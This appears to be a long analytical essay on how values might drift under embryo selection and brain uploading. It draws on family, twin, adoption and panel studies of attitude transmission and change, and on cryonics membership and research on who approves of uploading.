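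Each of the six exceptions concerns one child. If a hundred million couples each choose a slightly more dutiful child, no single choice is unsafe, inhuman or silencing, but the resulting society may be much less willing to question its rulers. The children's testimony would not reveal the problem either, since dutiful people might be content to be dutiful. Benson-Tilsen says that his list of exceptions is incomplete and that others may prove necessary, but a gradual change in what people value would be one of the harder problems to notice.

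### The girl chosen for conformity

In the online discussion of Benson-Tilsen's essay on "genomic emancipation", a reader made the worry more personal by imagining a boy called Jack who likes mathematics and chess. Jack's parents gave him greater abilities in one world but not in another. Both versions of Jack have the same values, and the unenhanced one would envy the enhanced one, so nearly any possible Jack would be glad of the help.

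Suppose that very conservative parents want a daughter, Sally, to carry on the family's traditions, and select her for conformity and social anxiety. A Sally whose temperament came from chance might have been liberal or conservative, and she would be outraged to hear that her parents had tried to make sure nobody like her would exist.

The reader first feared that Sally would select her own children for the same values, and they theirs, until whole lineages permanently held the founders' agenda. The reader later withdrew this claim as very unlikely but stood by the rest. The reader also first assumed that personality was about 70 per cent heritable, then found an analysis of many studies that put the figure at 40 per cent.

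The selection formula suggests that the retreat was sensible, at least for embryo selection. Take 40 per cent as the heritability of conformity, and imagine a perfect score that captures all of it. With ten embryos, Sally's parents could expect to move her by 1.54 × √0.2, or about 0.7 standard deviations. She would be more conformist than three girls in four, which also means that one girl in four is more conformist than Sally without anyone having selected her. If she marries an average man and they leave things to chance, their children should inherit about half of the shift, and her grandchildren a quarter. To lock in a lineage, every generation would have to want the same thing and pay for it again. Real scores would do worse than a perfect one, and Benson-Tilsen says that personality is harder to change than IQ. (The stronger genetic methods would weaken this reassurance.)

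It does less to ease the worry about society as a whole. If every couple used the perfect score in this way, the share of people as conformist as today's top 2 per cent would rise to about 8 per cent. Sally's parents would also raise her, and the reader's remaining objection was mostly that genes and upbringing would push in the same direction. The reader argued that people can escape indoctrination but cannot rewire their brains at will.

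Benson-Tilsen replied that parents already try to make their children kind or brave, and asked how doing this through genes differs morally from doing it through behaviour. He said that nobody knows how to make a child extremely obedient, and he thinks clinics should not offer it and mostly would not. He added that Sally could speak for herself, as long as somebody tells her what her parents chose.

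The reader answered that a girl bred for conformity might be the very person who keeps quiet. I think this is the best point in the exchange, because it applies to the whole scheme of learning from testimony. The exception for silencing covers a girl who cannot speak, but not one who can speak and would rather not upset her family. If her parents are conformists themselves, their choice gets extra protection because they are passing on their own traits. Benson-Tilsen admitted that weighing the voices of children whose parents had chosen for them was an interesting problem, and he did not claim to have solved it.

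They disagreed most deeply about whether values should be left to chance. The reader held that no set of values is better than another as long as it leaves other people's values alone, so the only impartial policy is to let values fall at random. Benson-Tilsen replied that no neutral default exists. The results of the genetic lottery reflect both evolution, which shaped temperaments for reproduction, and the social pressures that influenced who had children with whom. This process isn't fair to every possible Sally, and nobody designed it to be.

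He is right about that, and the reader conceded that the ideal was unattainable. But a lottery can be worth keeping even if it is biased. The case for leaving Sally's temperament to chance is that nobody with a stake in the result decides it. Her parents have an opinion about whether she should go to church, which evolution cannot have, and they will live with her for the next eighteen years, hoping that the selection worked.

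### Programmed children and open futures

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas centred his book *The Future of Human Nature* on that thought. Parents who bring up a child in their faith talk to her and set an example, and as a teenager she can tell them their reasons were bad. A genetic programme also reflects her parents' intentions, but it was never addressed to her and she cannot dispute it. Habermas thought that a person who learned of such a programme might no longer feel like the sole author of her own life, or the equal of the people who chose it. He made an exception for preventing serious disease, where one can presume the child would agree.

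This answers the question about genes and behaviour, but it applies better to editing than to embryo selection. Sally's parents picked her from ten embryos without altering her. If they had picked differently, another girl would have been born instead, so Sally could not have been freer. Habermas would probably reply that she still has to live with knowing why they picked her.

There is some evidence that such knowledge matters apart from the genes. A boy born through Graham's bank took school more seriously after his mother told him about his supposedly superior father. An opinion article in Live Science (2026) predicts a similar effect from embryo selection: parents will demand more of selected children, and children born without selection will face lower expectations. Even if selection barely changes a girl's temperament, her score could change how her parents treat her. If they expect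 her to be dutiful because of it, they may dismiss her first serious disagreement as a phase.

In a 1980 essay, the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have a right to an open future. This provides a test that does not depend on how the child feels about her origins. A child cannot yet use some rights, such as choosing a religion or a career, so adults hold them in trust for her. Parents can violate these rights years in advance by closing off the options. Feinberg was thinking about upbringing, including the dispute over Amish parents who took their children out of school at about fourteen.

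The test distinguishes Jack's case from Sally's fairly well. More intelligence opens careers to Jack without closing many, while anxiety and conformity would make it harder for Sally to leave the life her parents planned. By this test, some choices that Benson-Tilsen would protect are also wrong, such as a blind couple's choice of a blind child. But the test works poorly for ordinary temperament, because bold and cautious children each have some futures that the other lacks. No child gets every option, and parents who took the right literally would have to consider what they were crowding out before teaching a child the violin, or even their own language.

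A more modest rule would let parents select only traits that help with almost any plan of life. Benson-Tilsen asked the reader whether bravery and willpower would qualify, and the reader accepted bravery, kindness and wisdom on those grounds. Even choosing these traits favors some values over others, because people disagree about what counts as kindness, and a government that wants soldiers also approves of bravery.

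The legal scholar Dov Fox found a different problem with all-purpose traits in *The Illiberality of Liberal Eugenics*, an essay Benson-Tilsen referred readers to. Liberal states make schooling compulsory because every child will need it, whatever she later wants. If general intelligence or resistance to disease is useful in the same way, and if the genetic methods are safe, the same reasoning seems to justify compulsory enhancement. Fox took this as a reason to doubt the liberal theory that leads to that conclusion.

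This is awkward for Benson-Tilsen, who protects the freedom to leave a child's genome alone more strongly than any other. He considered an exception for conditions that would leave a child suffering and never able to say so. He found the case hard but leaned towards allowing no exceptions, so that people who abhor the technology could at least be sure that nobody would force it on them. That is more a political compromise than an answer to Fox, but it may be more valuable than an answer, because a state that could require parents to select for intelligence might next require them to select for a temperament that suits the state, and it would be choosing for every family at once.

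For the near future, companies will decide which temperaments parents can select for. Benson-Tilsen would mostly trust clinicians, genetic counsellors and professional bodies to rule out the worst choices. But the American professional body has already said that clinics should not offer polygenic screening, and companies sell it anyway. If a company found that parents would pay for a dutiful child, probably no one in the United States would stop it from selling that screening.

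## What long-running family studies show about inherited and learned values

Most people grow up to share some of their parents' political and religious views and drop the rest. How much they share, and whether the similarity comes from genes or upbringing, limits what parents can achieve by choosing a child's genome. Uploads would all start out as adults, so for them it matters more whether people's values keep changing in adulthood.

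### Parents and children since 1965

In 1965 researchers at the University of Michigan interviewed 1,669 seniors at 97 American high schools and, separately, 1,562 of their parents. They asked the parents directly because teenagers often wrongly assume that their parents agree with them. M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi published the first comparison in 1968. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 0 when a parent's answer doesn't help predict the child's and 1 when the two match perfectly.

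| Attitude | Agreement between parent and child |
|---|---|
| Party identification | 0.47 |
| Federal action to integrate schools | 0.34 |
| Prayer in public schools | 0.29 |
| Letting an elected communist take office | 0.13 |
| Cynicism about politics | 0.12 |
| Allowing speeches against churches and religion | 0.05 |

Only 7 per cent of the students backed one major party while their parent backed the other. But a parent's view on whether an atheist should be allowed to give a speech barely predicted the child's. Children hear about parties at every election, while few families discuss the rights of atheists. People also answer abstract questions inconsistently, which lowers the correlation even when a child has learned the parent's view. Still, the weak correlation matters because tolerance of unpopular speech is closer to a value than a party label is.

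The researchers surveyed the students again in 1973, 1982 and 1997, and in the last round also surveyed more than 700 of the students' own children. By their mid-twenties, the students agreed less with their parents than before. In 2009 Jennings, Laura Stoker and Jake Bowers compared the students and their parents with the students and their children, and found much the same pattern in both pairs. Children resembled their parents most when the parents cared about politics and held the same views year after year. Children who took on their parents' politics early also changed less as young adults.

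Even strongly transmitted values fade quickly, as Sally's selected conformity would. If children keep about half of their parents' distance from the national average, as roughly happened with party affiliation, the great-grandchildren keep about an eighth. Ordinary parents acting alone cannot prevent this, but a community can by running its own schools and marrying within itself, as the Amish do.

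### Genes, the home and everything else

A child of two socialists has their genes and their bookshelves, so comparing parents with children cannot show which of the two mattered. Twins can help. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home. If identical twins agree more than fraternal twins do, the classic method puts the extra agreement down to genes:

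genes = 2 × (*r*ᵢ − *r*f)

shared home = 2 × *r*f − *r*ᵢ

everything else = 1 − *r*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is the correlation between identical twins and *r*f the correlation between fraternal twins. The difference is doubled because fraternal twins are half as genetically similar as identical twins. "Everything else" covers friends, jobs, accidents and any error in the questionnaire.

Peter Hatemi and colleagues pooled political results from 12,000 pairs of twins in 2014. In *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024) give the averages from Hatemi's study as 0.40 for genes, 0.18 for the shared home and 0.42 for everything else. Those shares imply correlations of 0.58 for identical twins and 0.38 for fraternal twins.

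Critics mostly dispute the assumption that both kinds of twins have equally similar environments. Identical twins spend more time together and have more friends in common, so they may influence each other more. If this added just 0.05 to their correlation, the true share for genes would be 0.30 and the share for the home 0.23. The method is sensitive to such small errors because it doubles the difference between the two kinds of twins' correlations.

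A second problem biases the estimate in the opposite direction. People tend to marry partners with similar politics, so fraternal twins probably share more than half of the relevant variants. If they shared 60 per cent, the same correlations would imply 0.50 for genes and only 0.08 for the home. So 0.40 is a reasonable middle figure, but it isn't precise to two decimal places.

Individual attitudes also vary widely around this average. Party identification is the attitude that parents pass on best, and they do so mostly by teaching it. John Alford, Carolyn Funk and John Hibbing estimated in 2005 that genes accounted for only 14 per cent of the differences in party identification among American twins, and the shared home for 41 per cent.

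Genes have more influence on how religious people are as they grow up, and the shared home has less. In 2005 Laura Koenig and colleagues asked 273 pairs of male twins, aged 33 on average, how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Genes accounted for 12 per cent of the differences in adolescence and 44 per cent in adulthood, while the shared home accounted for 56 per cent in adolescence and 18 per cent in adulthood. The adolescent figures rely on the men's memories, and twins may remember a common past in similar ways. But political attitudes follow a similar course, with a sizeable genetic influence appearing in the early twenties among people who have left home. Children who live with their parents go to their parents' church, and after they leave, their own temperament has more influence on whether they keep going.

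Twin studies conflict on whether moral attitudes are heritable. In 2017, Kevin Smith and colleagues found little evidence that "moral foundations", basic concerns such as fairness, loyalty and purity, were heritable or even stable over time. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates later reported strong heritability for the same concerns, using a statistical model that estimates what several measures have in common. The disagreement may be partly due to measurement, because a questionnaire that gives different results each time makes any trait look less heritable than it is.

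Adoption studies avoid the assumption about twins, because adoptive parents share a home with the child but no recent ancestry. In 2021 Emily Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were by then over 30. They measured seven attitudes and found that parents had passed on most of them through both genes and upbringing. The genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism, while the effects of upbringing were largest for egalitarianism and for where people placed themselves on the political scale from left to right.

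Adoption studies have their own weaknesses. Agencies screen the parents, so adoptive homes vary less than homes in general, which can make upbringing look less important than it is. Agencies may also match children to families. The Korean adoptees in this sample joined their families before the age of two, and the parents had little information they could have used to choose a child. Among the adoptees of European ancestry, however, family characteristics predicted the children's polygenic scores, so the matching was probably not random.

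The calculation for Robert Graham's sperm bank also assumed a heritability of about 0.4, so a shift of 0.2 standard deviations towards the donors' politics was a fair guess if the donors really were a full standard deviation from average. But heritability doesn't limit how far a whole society's values can shift, because people's grandchildren can all differ from them in the same direction while having almost the same genes.

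### What choosing for intelligence would do to politics

Embryo screening companies sell predictions of IQ but not of political views. Across many studies, people who score higher on intelligence tests are somewhat less authoritarian and more socially liberal. If intelligence helps cause those views, parents who select for it will unintentionally shift their children's politics.

Edwards and colleagues tested this in the Minnesota families that Willoughby's team had used. The sample included 293 biological children and 326 adoptees, 248 of them born in South Korea. They took full IQ tests at about age 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32, between 2017 and 2023. One statement on the authoritarianism scale was that obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues children should learn, which is close to what Sally's parents hoped to select for.

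The researchers used genes to separate the effects of intelligence from those of upbringing. Each child inherits a random mix of the parents' genes, so the home cannot push a child's polygenic score above or below the average of the parents' scores. If children who score above that average have different politics from those who score below it, the genes, or something they affect, must be responsible. Embryo selection chooses among embryos that differ through the same random process, so this is the right study for predicting its effects.

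With the parents' scores held constant, one extra standard deviation on the score for cognitive performance went with a move of 0.18 standard deviations to the left. The measure combined authoritarianism, egalitarianism, social liberalism and economic views. For the best of ten embryos, the selection formula (in which √½ is about 0.71) gives a shift of

1.54 × 0.71 × 0.18 ≈ 0.20 standard deviations

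That happens to match the sperm-bank example, so about 58 per cent of these children would stand to the left of the average person.

The 0.18 estimate is uncertain. It comes from 438 people and has a standard error of 0.09, so the plausible range for the embryo shift runs from about zero to 0.39. Edwards and colleagues calculate that their test had only about a 40 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. A study this small usually overestimates any effect it does detect, as they acknowledge. A larger Swedish comparison within families found 0.14 on social attitudes, though it used a score for years of education.

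The shift can also be estimated from measured IQ. Among siblings in the Minnesota sample, each extra standard deviation of IQ went with views 0.26 standard deviations further left. The newest commercial score should give a couple with ten embryos a gain of 7.1 IQ points, or 0.47 standard deviations, which implies a shift of only 0.12. But the score used in the Minnesota study was weaker than the newest commercial one, and if the whole effect comes through intelligence, the better score would raise the 0.20 estimate to about 0.28. The shift is therefore probably between 0.1 and 0.3 standard deviations. With the strong genetic methods, a gain of 30 IQ points would imply a shift of about half a standard deviation even on the lower sibling estimate, if the relationship held for gains that large.

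Whether such a shift would count as value drift depends on how intelligence changes people's opinions. More intelligent people may understand more about how the world works and revise their opinions accordingly, and their parents might well approve of that. They may also be quicker to notice which opinions are prestigious. Or the same genes may affect both intelligence and a trait such as openness to experience, in which case the shift would not come from learning. The study does not show which explanation is correct. Holding education and income constant reduced the effect of the score from 0.18 to 0.11, which was no longer distinguishable from zero, so part of the effect may come from spending longer at university.

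The link between intelligence and political views can also change direction. Earlier research had linked higher intelligence with slightly more conservative economic views, but the Minnesota study linked it with less conservative ones. Edwards and colleagues speculate that during the 2010s educated people moved left on social issues and then adopted the economic views of their new allies. Religiousness hardly differed between siblings with higher and lower IQs. A child conceived in 2027 will form political opinions in the 2040s, so selecting for intelligence now may push that child towards whatever intelligent people believe then.

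Generations differ anyway, so the shift should be compared with the usual differences between them. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, analysed 283 questions from the General Social Survey, which has interviewed samples of American adults since 1972. For each question, he calculated the share of variation in answers associated with the year of the survey and the respondent's year of birth, then took the square root. The result is roughly the distance, in standard deviations, between a typical group's average and the overall average. The median across questions was 0.18, and the figure for approval of gay marriage, one of the fastest-changing attitudes, was 0.40.

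Converting this into a gap between generations requires guessing that attitudes changed steadily. Birth years in half a century of surveys have a standard deviation of somewhat over 20 years, so 0.18 would be about the distance between people born 20 years apart. Choosing one embryo in ten would then move a child's politics about as far as being born a generation later moves a typical attitude. This comparison slightly overstates the relative effect of embryo selection, because single survey questions are noisier than the Minnesota scale, and noise makes real change look smaller.

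Cultural change affects the values of society as a whole far more than embryo selection would, because it reaches nearly everyone born in a generation, while selection reaches only children whose parents pay for it. If one child in a hundred were selected, the national average would move by 0.002 standard deviations. Selection would also mostly push values in the direction they were already moving, since Americans born in the 1980s and 1990s were more liberal than those born before 1930 on 60 per cent of Hout's questions and more conservative on 5 per cent.

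### How little adults change

In a 1972 survey, over 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the survey dropped the question. Millions of people may have changed their minds, or supporters may have died and been replaced by people who had never agreed with them. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) sets out what each explanation predicts about a person who answers the same question several times.

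Under the active-updating model, people start from their last answer and adjust it:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *v*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the answer at time *t*, and *v*ₜ is whatever has influenced the person since, such as a new colleague or a news story. Each change becomes the starting point for the next answer. Under the settled-dispositions model, people have a fixed tendency *U*, formed before the survey began, and wander around it:

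*y*ₜ = *U* + *v*ₜ

A woman who has just read a moving article might give an unusual answer this year, but two years later she will have returned to her usual one.

Three interviews are enough to tell the models apart. If people update, the second answer should predict the third much better than the first does, because it already includes everything that happened up to then. If people are settled, the first and second answers are equally good clues to *U*, so they should predict the third equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated

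expected *y*₃ = α + β × [φ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)*y*₁]

in which β shows how consistent people are overall and φ how much of the weight falls on the more recent answer. A φ of 0.5 means settled, and values towards 1 mean updating.

They applied this to 183 General Social Survey questions that the same people answered three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. For most questions φ lay between 0.5 and 0.6, and 40 per cent of the questions showed no evidence of updating. When asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 of 2,259 people changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If their answers had only been varying around a fixed view, about half of them, or 129, should have kept the new answer in the third interview, but 147 did. So only about 18 people, fewer than one in a hundred, seem to have changed their minds for good.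 This question showed more updating than most.

Lasting change was somewhat more common among the young. Signs of updating on general trust in other people and on political views disappeared after age 30. But most questions showed no clear difference by age, and older people updated more on eight questions.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, repeated the exercise with a method that fits all three answers together. Treating each panel separately gave them 536 tests, of which 71 per cent favoured settled dispositions, 16 per cent favoured active updating, and the rest were inconclusive. Only the questions about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun at home favoured updating in every panel. The gun question is a useful check on the method, because a gun bought one year is usually still in the house two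 years later.

These studies followed people for only about four years, so they could easily miss slow change. The first method also ignores any shift that moves everybody the same way, because the constant α absorbs it, so it could miss a change in views across a whole society.

In the main reply, *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, Lersch (2023) used longer records from six panel studies and found strong evidence that adults change persistently over their lives, partly in response to what happens to them. But the lasting changes were small compared with the stable differences between people. In *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) argue that the two sides disagreed mostly because they asked whether people change instead of how much. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries,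 they found that change within a person was common but generally small. In the United States, it was less common among college graduates than among people without a degree.

Adults' values do change, but slowly. They may also shift in a regular way with age. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) reports new research that found predictable changes over the course of life.

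### How much change comes from replacement

Because adults change their views slowly, much social change must come from younger cohorts replacing older ones. Hout separated the differences between birth cohorts from the changes within each cohort over time. The differences between cohorts were larger on 195 of his 283 questions (69 per cent), though the balance varies widely from one question to another.

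| Attitude | Difference between cohorts | Change within cohorts |
|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties for an atheist | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| People who want children should marry | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Men should be the breadwinners | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Approval of gay marriage | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Legalising marijuana | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Confidence in banks | 0.13 | 0.22 |

Tolerance for atheists grew almost entirely because less tolerant generations died, rather than because individuals became more tolerant. On gay marriage, people who were already adults changed their views about as much as cohorts differed, so many adults can change their minds when an issue is prominent enough.

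The 69 per cent is a share of questions, not the share of all change that replacement caused. It probably also overstates the role of cohorts, which had more room to differ because the birth years in the data span more than a century and the surveys only 46 years. Change within cohorts mixes the effects of events with those of growing older. Replacement seems to be the larger cause of change in most American attitudes, and close to the only cause in some.

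Some attitudes change little even as new generations replace older ones. Over half a century, attitudes to abortion and gun regulation stayed roughly the same, ranking 237th and 251st of the 283 for total change.

### A society without new generations

Values would still change from one generation to the next under genetic enhancement. Selected children would still spend their teens and early twenties among people their own age, and the shared home would explain less of their outlook as they grew up. Their parents' choice of embryo might shift their views by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the period they were born into might shift them about as much on an ordinary question and more on one like gay marriage. However brilliant these children were, their different opinions would change a country's policies only if the older generation eventually retired and let them take over.

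A population that always consisted of the same adults would not show most of the change in the top half of that table. The survey evidence suggests that if Americans had stopped dying and having children in 1972, they would be almost as unwilling today as they were then to let an atheist teach or give a speech. They might still have come to accept gay marriage, but more slowly.

Slow change adds up over a long enough life, even in adults with settled views. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of making a lasting switch on some yes-or-no question every two years, which is more than Kiley and Vaisey found for most questions. After a century, about 32 per cent would hold the opposite view from the one they started with. But if as many people switched one way as the other, an evenly divided population would stay evenly divided, and its collective decisions might hardly change. An upload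 restarted from a saved state would also lose any changes it had undergone since that state was saved.

How well these findings apply to uploads depends on why adults' values settle, which the surveys don't establish. If brains become less open to new values with age, a faithful copy of a 50-year-old would be no more open than the original unless someone deliberately altered it. If values settle because people keep the same spouse, job and friends year after year, an upload placed among new people might keep changing for a long time. Some of the evidence points to circumstances. Churchgoing and party membership, which other people can see and reinforce, changed more lastingly than private opinions, and Lersch found that lasting change depended partly on what people had lived through. But whoever ran an upload would largely decide whom it spent time with and what it experienced.

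## Who would be the first people scanned

The first person to give up their brain to be scanned for uploading would probably be a secular, well-educated man from a rich country, most likely the United States. This prediction is based mainly on who has signed up for something similar, so it could be wrong if whoever pays for the scanning recruits differently.

### From a fly's brain to a human one

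The fruit fly has the largest brain that researchers have both mapped in full and simulated. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, compare five animals:

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | Largest map that shows synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 0.002 mm³ | Whole nervous system |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ | Whole brain imaged, map unfinished |
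| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ | Whole brain |
| Mouse | 70 million | 420–460 mm³ | 1 mm³ |
| Human | 86 billion | 1–1.5 million mm³ | About 1 mm³ |

The human sample mapped so far is 0.00007 per cent of a brain. In September 2026 Google Research announced a map of a male fly's nervous system with more than 166,000 neurons, according to TechSpot's *Google mapped a fly's nervous system* (2026). Maps of the zebrafish brain and part of a mouse brain should follow, but Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* says that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". Recording the activity of a working brain is harder still. Even in the worm, researchers have individually recorded only about half the neurons.

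The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that in 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. In the demonstration, the virtual fly follows taste cues towards some banana, stops to groom off imaginary dust, and then eats.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is much more modest. The wiring comes from a real fly, and each of about 140,000 model neurons adds up incoming signals, which fade over time, and fires when the total is high enough. But of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands down from a fly's brain, Eon used only a few, and it chose by hand how strongly each should affect the body. Software trained to imitate real flies moves the legs. Eon calls the simulated visual system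 somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does.

The best-known emulation of 2026 reproduces some of what a fly can do but very little of what motivates it. The model largely leaves out hunger, arousal, hormones and learning, which are the closest thing a fly has to values. A real fly, for example, responds to sugar differently when it has just eaten.

Eon's target for the mouse looks very ambitious. According to Asimov Press, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging one mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Correcting the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Tracing software has since become much better, but nobody has a complete map of a mouse brain to emulate.

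A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Researchers have run networks of simplified neurons approaching human size on large computer clusters, but without a map of a human brain they could not have reproduced any particular person's wiring. Max Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation was the late 2040s. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says "likely a few decades away", while the median guess in a survey of neuroscientists was around 2125. AI may bring these dates forward, but *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) attributes the slow progress mainly to a shortage of experimental data, and even with better algorithms, researchers will still need microscopes and brains to collect it.

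### What narrows the pool

Because scanning destroys the brain, the first candidates will be dead or dying. Cryonics organisations, which freeze people in the hope that future technology can revive them, have to wait until a doctor declares death. A terminally ill person in a place that allows assisted dying could perhaps choose when to die and have a scanning team ready. Either way, most candidates would be old. Someone who dies at 80 in 2050 was born in 1970, and would carry forward the values of a generation that younger people were already replacing.

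The manner of death also matters. A stroke or dementia damages the brain beforehand, and a person who dies alone may not be found for hours, while the brain decays. Even a well-preserved brain may not hold enough information for an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues say that inferring a brain's function directly from its structure is an unsolved challenge. The neuroscientists who guessed 2125 put the chance that a preserved brain's structure is enough at about 40 per cent. If it isn't, emulation would require volunteers who had let researchers record their brain activity for months before death, which would exclude nearly everyone already in storage.

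Arranging for preservation is fairly cheap. In 2022, the American cryonics organisation Alcor charged new adult members annual dues of $15 for each year of their age, so a 30-year-old paid $450 a year, according to its *Membership Dues*. The preservation itself costs extra, which members can cover with life insurance.

Recent projects to scan zebrafish brains cost about $100 per neuron, and at that price scanning one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* uses a budget of $100 billion for a human map, which requires the price to fall to little more than $1 per neuron. Hardly any volunteer could pay $100 billion, so whoever funded the scan would choose whose brain to scan.

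The first scans might be paid for by a government, a company or a coalition like the one that runs CERN, the European physics laboratory. The funder might prefer a famous scientist, a generous donor or the person with the best-preserved tissue, or it might choose for wisdom, as the researcher Cole Wyeth proposes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation. In a field that small, a few people's preferences could determine who is scanned first.

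The volunteer must also have consented to more than dying or donating tissue. Someone signing a consent form in 2030 would have to agree to let strangers restart, copy and employ their mind decades later. Children and people with advanced dementia cannot agree to that, and many healthy adults would have trouble explaining what they had agreed to.

### The people who have already signed up

Cryonics members come closest to being volunteers for uploading. Alcor had 1,397 members at the end of 2021, and Cryonics Society's *FutureNews* reports that membership has passed 1,500. At the end of 2020, 134 of the 181 people Alcor had in storage (74 per cent) were men.

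Most cryonics members live in the United States. In 2022 only 203 of Alcor's 1,384 members lived elsewhere, 117 of them in Canada or Britain, according to *Membership Statistics* in its magazine. An archived list from the Cryonics Institute, in Michigan, shows 1,134 members in the United States, 111 in Britain, three in China and one in India. Alcor had no members in China or India, so those two countries, with more than a third of the world's people, had four of the two organizations' roughly 3,000 members.

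The fullest account of what these people believe is a 2022 survey of 244 people by Max Marty, who writes about cryonics. According to Cryonics Society's *13 Surprising Things We've Learned About Cryonicists*, about 85 per cent were men, their average age was 43, and about a quarter had children. About 31 per cent of their degrees were in computer science. Just over half were atheists, but the summary gives inconsistent figures for how many were religious, ranging from about a tenth to a quarter.

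Politically they were more mixed than their reputation suggests. About 31 per cent were libertarians, and almost as many were progressives or social democrats. A group of uploads drawn from them would disagree about taxes and many other issues, but would include almost no conservatives.

Marty recruited mostly through online cryonics communities, and only about 55 per cent of his respondents had completed their arrangements, so the percentages may not describe members as a whole. The sources on membership give no incomes. Alcor's dues suggest that a middle-class American can afford to join, but they don't show who does.

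Many cryonicists don't want to become software. In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, Marty reports that about half of respondents thought a digital copy made by destroying their brain would be them in the ways that matter. About 45 per cent denied that anything non-organic could be conscious, even in principle. In his experience, supporters of uploading tend to be rationalists (members of an online movement devoted to better reasoning) or people close to that movement. If he is right, fewer people would volunteer for scanning than belong to cryonics organisations, and the volunteers would be more alike than the members are.

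Marty also asked people to imagine waking from cryonic suspension to learn that someone had copied their mind and set it to menial work such as running space probes. A third of those who found this plausible were very bothered by it. So even someone who hopes to be revived might refuse to be copied, which is a problem for an organisation that wants uploads because it can copy them.

Far more people like the idea of cryonics than sign up for it. In *The promise of scientific immortality*, Waite and Spencer (2022) analysed a 2021 survey of 5,153 British adults, 13 per cent of whom said they would like to be frozen after death so they could be revived centuries later. That proportion of British adults would be about seven million people, but Alcor and the Cryonics Institute list only about 150 members in Britain.

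Those seven million would also be a more varied group. In the survey, 18 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women liked the idea, so men would make up about 69 per cent of the willing, compared with 85 per cent of Marty's respondents. People who definitely believed in life after death were as likely to say yes as people who definitely did not, at 13 per cent each. Regular worshippers were less keen, at 8 per cent against 14 per cent of those who never attended services, but the gap is much too small to explain why atheists dominate cryonics. The subculture around cryonics probably matters more. However, respondents could say yes without committing to anything, and the survey had no question about uploading.

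### Who approves of uploading

Several writers on AI safety fear that a callous or power-hungry person would push hardest to be the first upload, hoping to gain superhuman abilities. Michael Laakasuo, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, has led several studies of what kind of person approves of uploading.

For *The dark path to eternal life* (2021), Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues recruited 1,007 native English speakers online. Participants filled in personality questionnaires and judged 12 moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a bystander off a footbridge to save several others. Then they read a story in which a scientist injects himself with tiny robots that replace his neurons one by one and copy his mind to a computer. His body collapses and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants judged whether he had acted morally, whether the law should allow what he did and whether he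 deserved punishment.

The first column of figures below shows each trait's correlation with approval. As an illustration, the last column assumes that only the 1 per cent of people who approve most strongly would volunteer. Their approval would average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and multiplying this by each correlation gives their expected position on that trait.

| Trait | Correlation with approval | Volunteers' average, in standard deviations |
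|---|---|---|
| Sexual disgust | −0.32 | −0.85 |
| Utilitarian answers to the dilemmas | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| Psychopathy | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Narcissism | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Machiavellianism here means a cold, calculating readiness to manipulate people. On these figures, about one volunteer in five would be as Machiavellian as the top tenth of the sample, twice the normal share. That is worth guarding against when choosing a few people whose copies may become powerful, although most volunteers would score below that level.

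The evidence for even this is shaky. Before collecting any data, Laakasuo and colleagues predicted that psychopathy would be associated with approval of uploading. When they removed a weak link from their statistical model, psychopathy no longer had a significant effect, so they tried Machiavellianism instead and found a stronger connection. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and the result still needs to be confirmed in a new sample. The participants were also unusually well educated, with about 60 per cent holding a degree.

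More importantly, people can approve of an upload without volunteering to become one. The questions asked whether a fictional scientist had done wrong, so someone who rarely condemns anyone would score high even with no wish to do the same, and manipulative people may be slow to condemn. To test the worry, researchers would have to offer people something that requires money or effort, such as a place on a real preservation programme, and see who takes it.

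The results suggest a more ordinary kind of bias, since approval was more strongly associated with utilitarian judgements and low sensitivity to sexual disgust than with any dark trait. Conservatives approved less even after the researchers controlled for disgust. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023), in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality*, found the least approval among people who believed in a soul or an afterlife and also felt strongly that their own existence mattered. That study also had 1,007 participants, so its sample may be the same and it shouldn't count as independent support.

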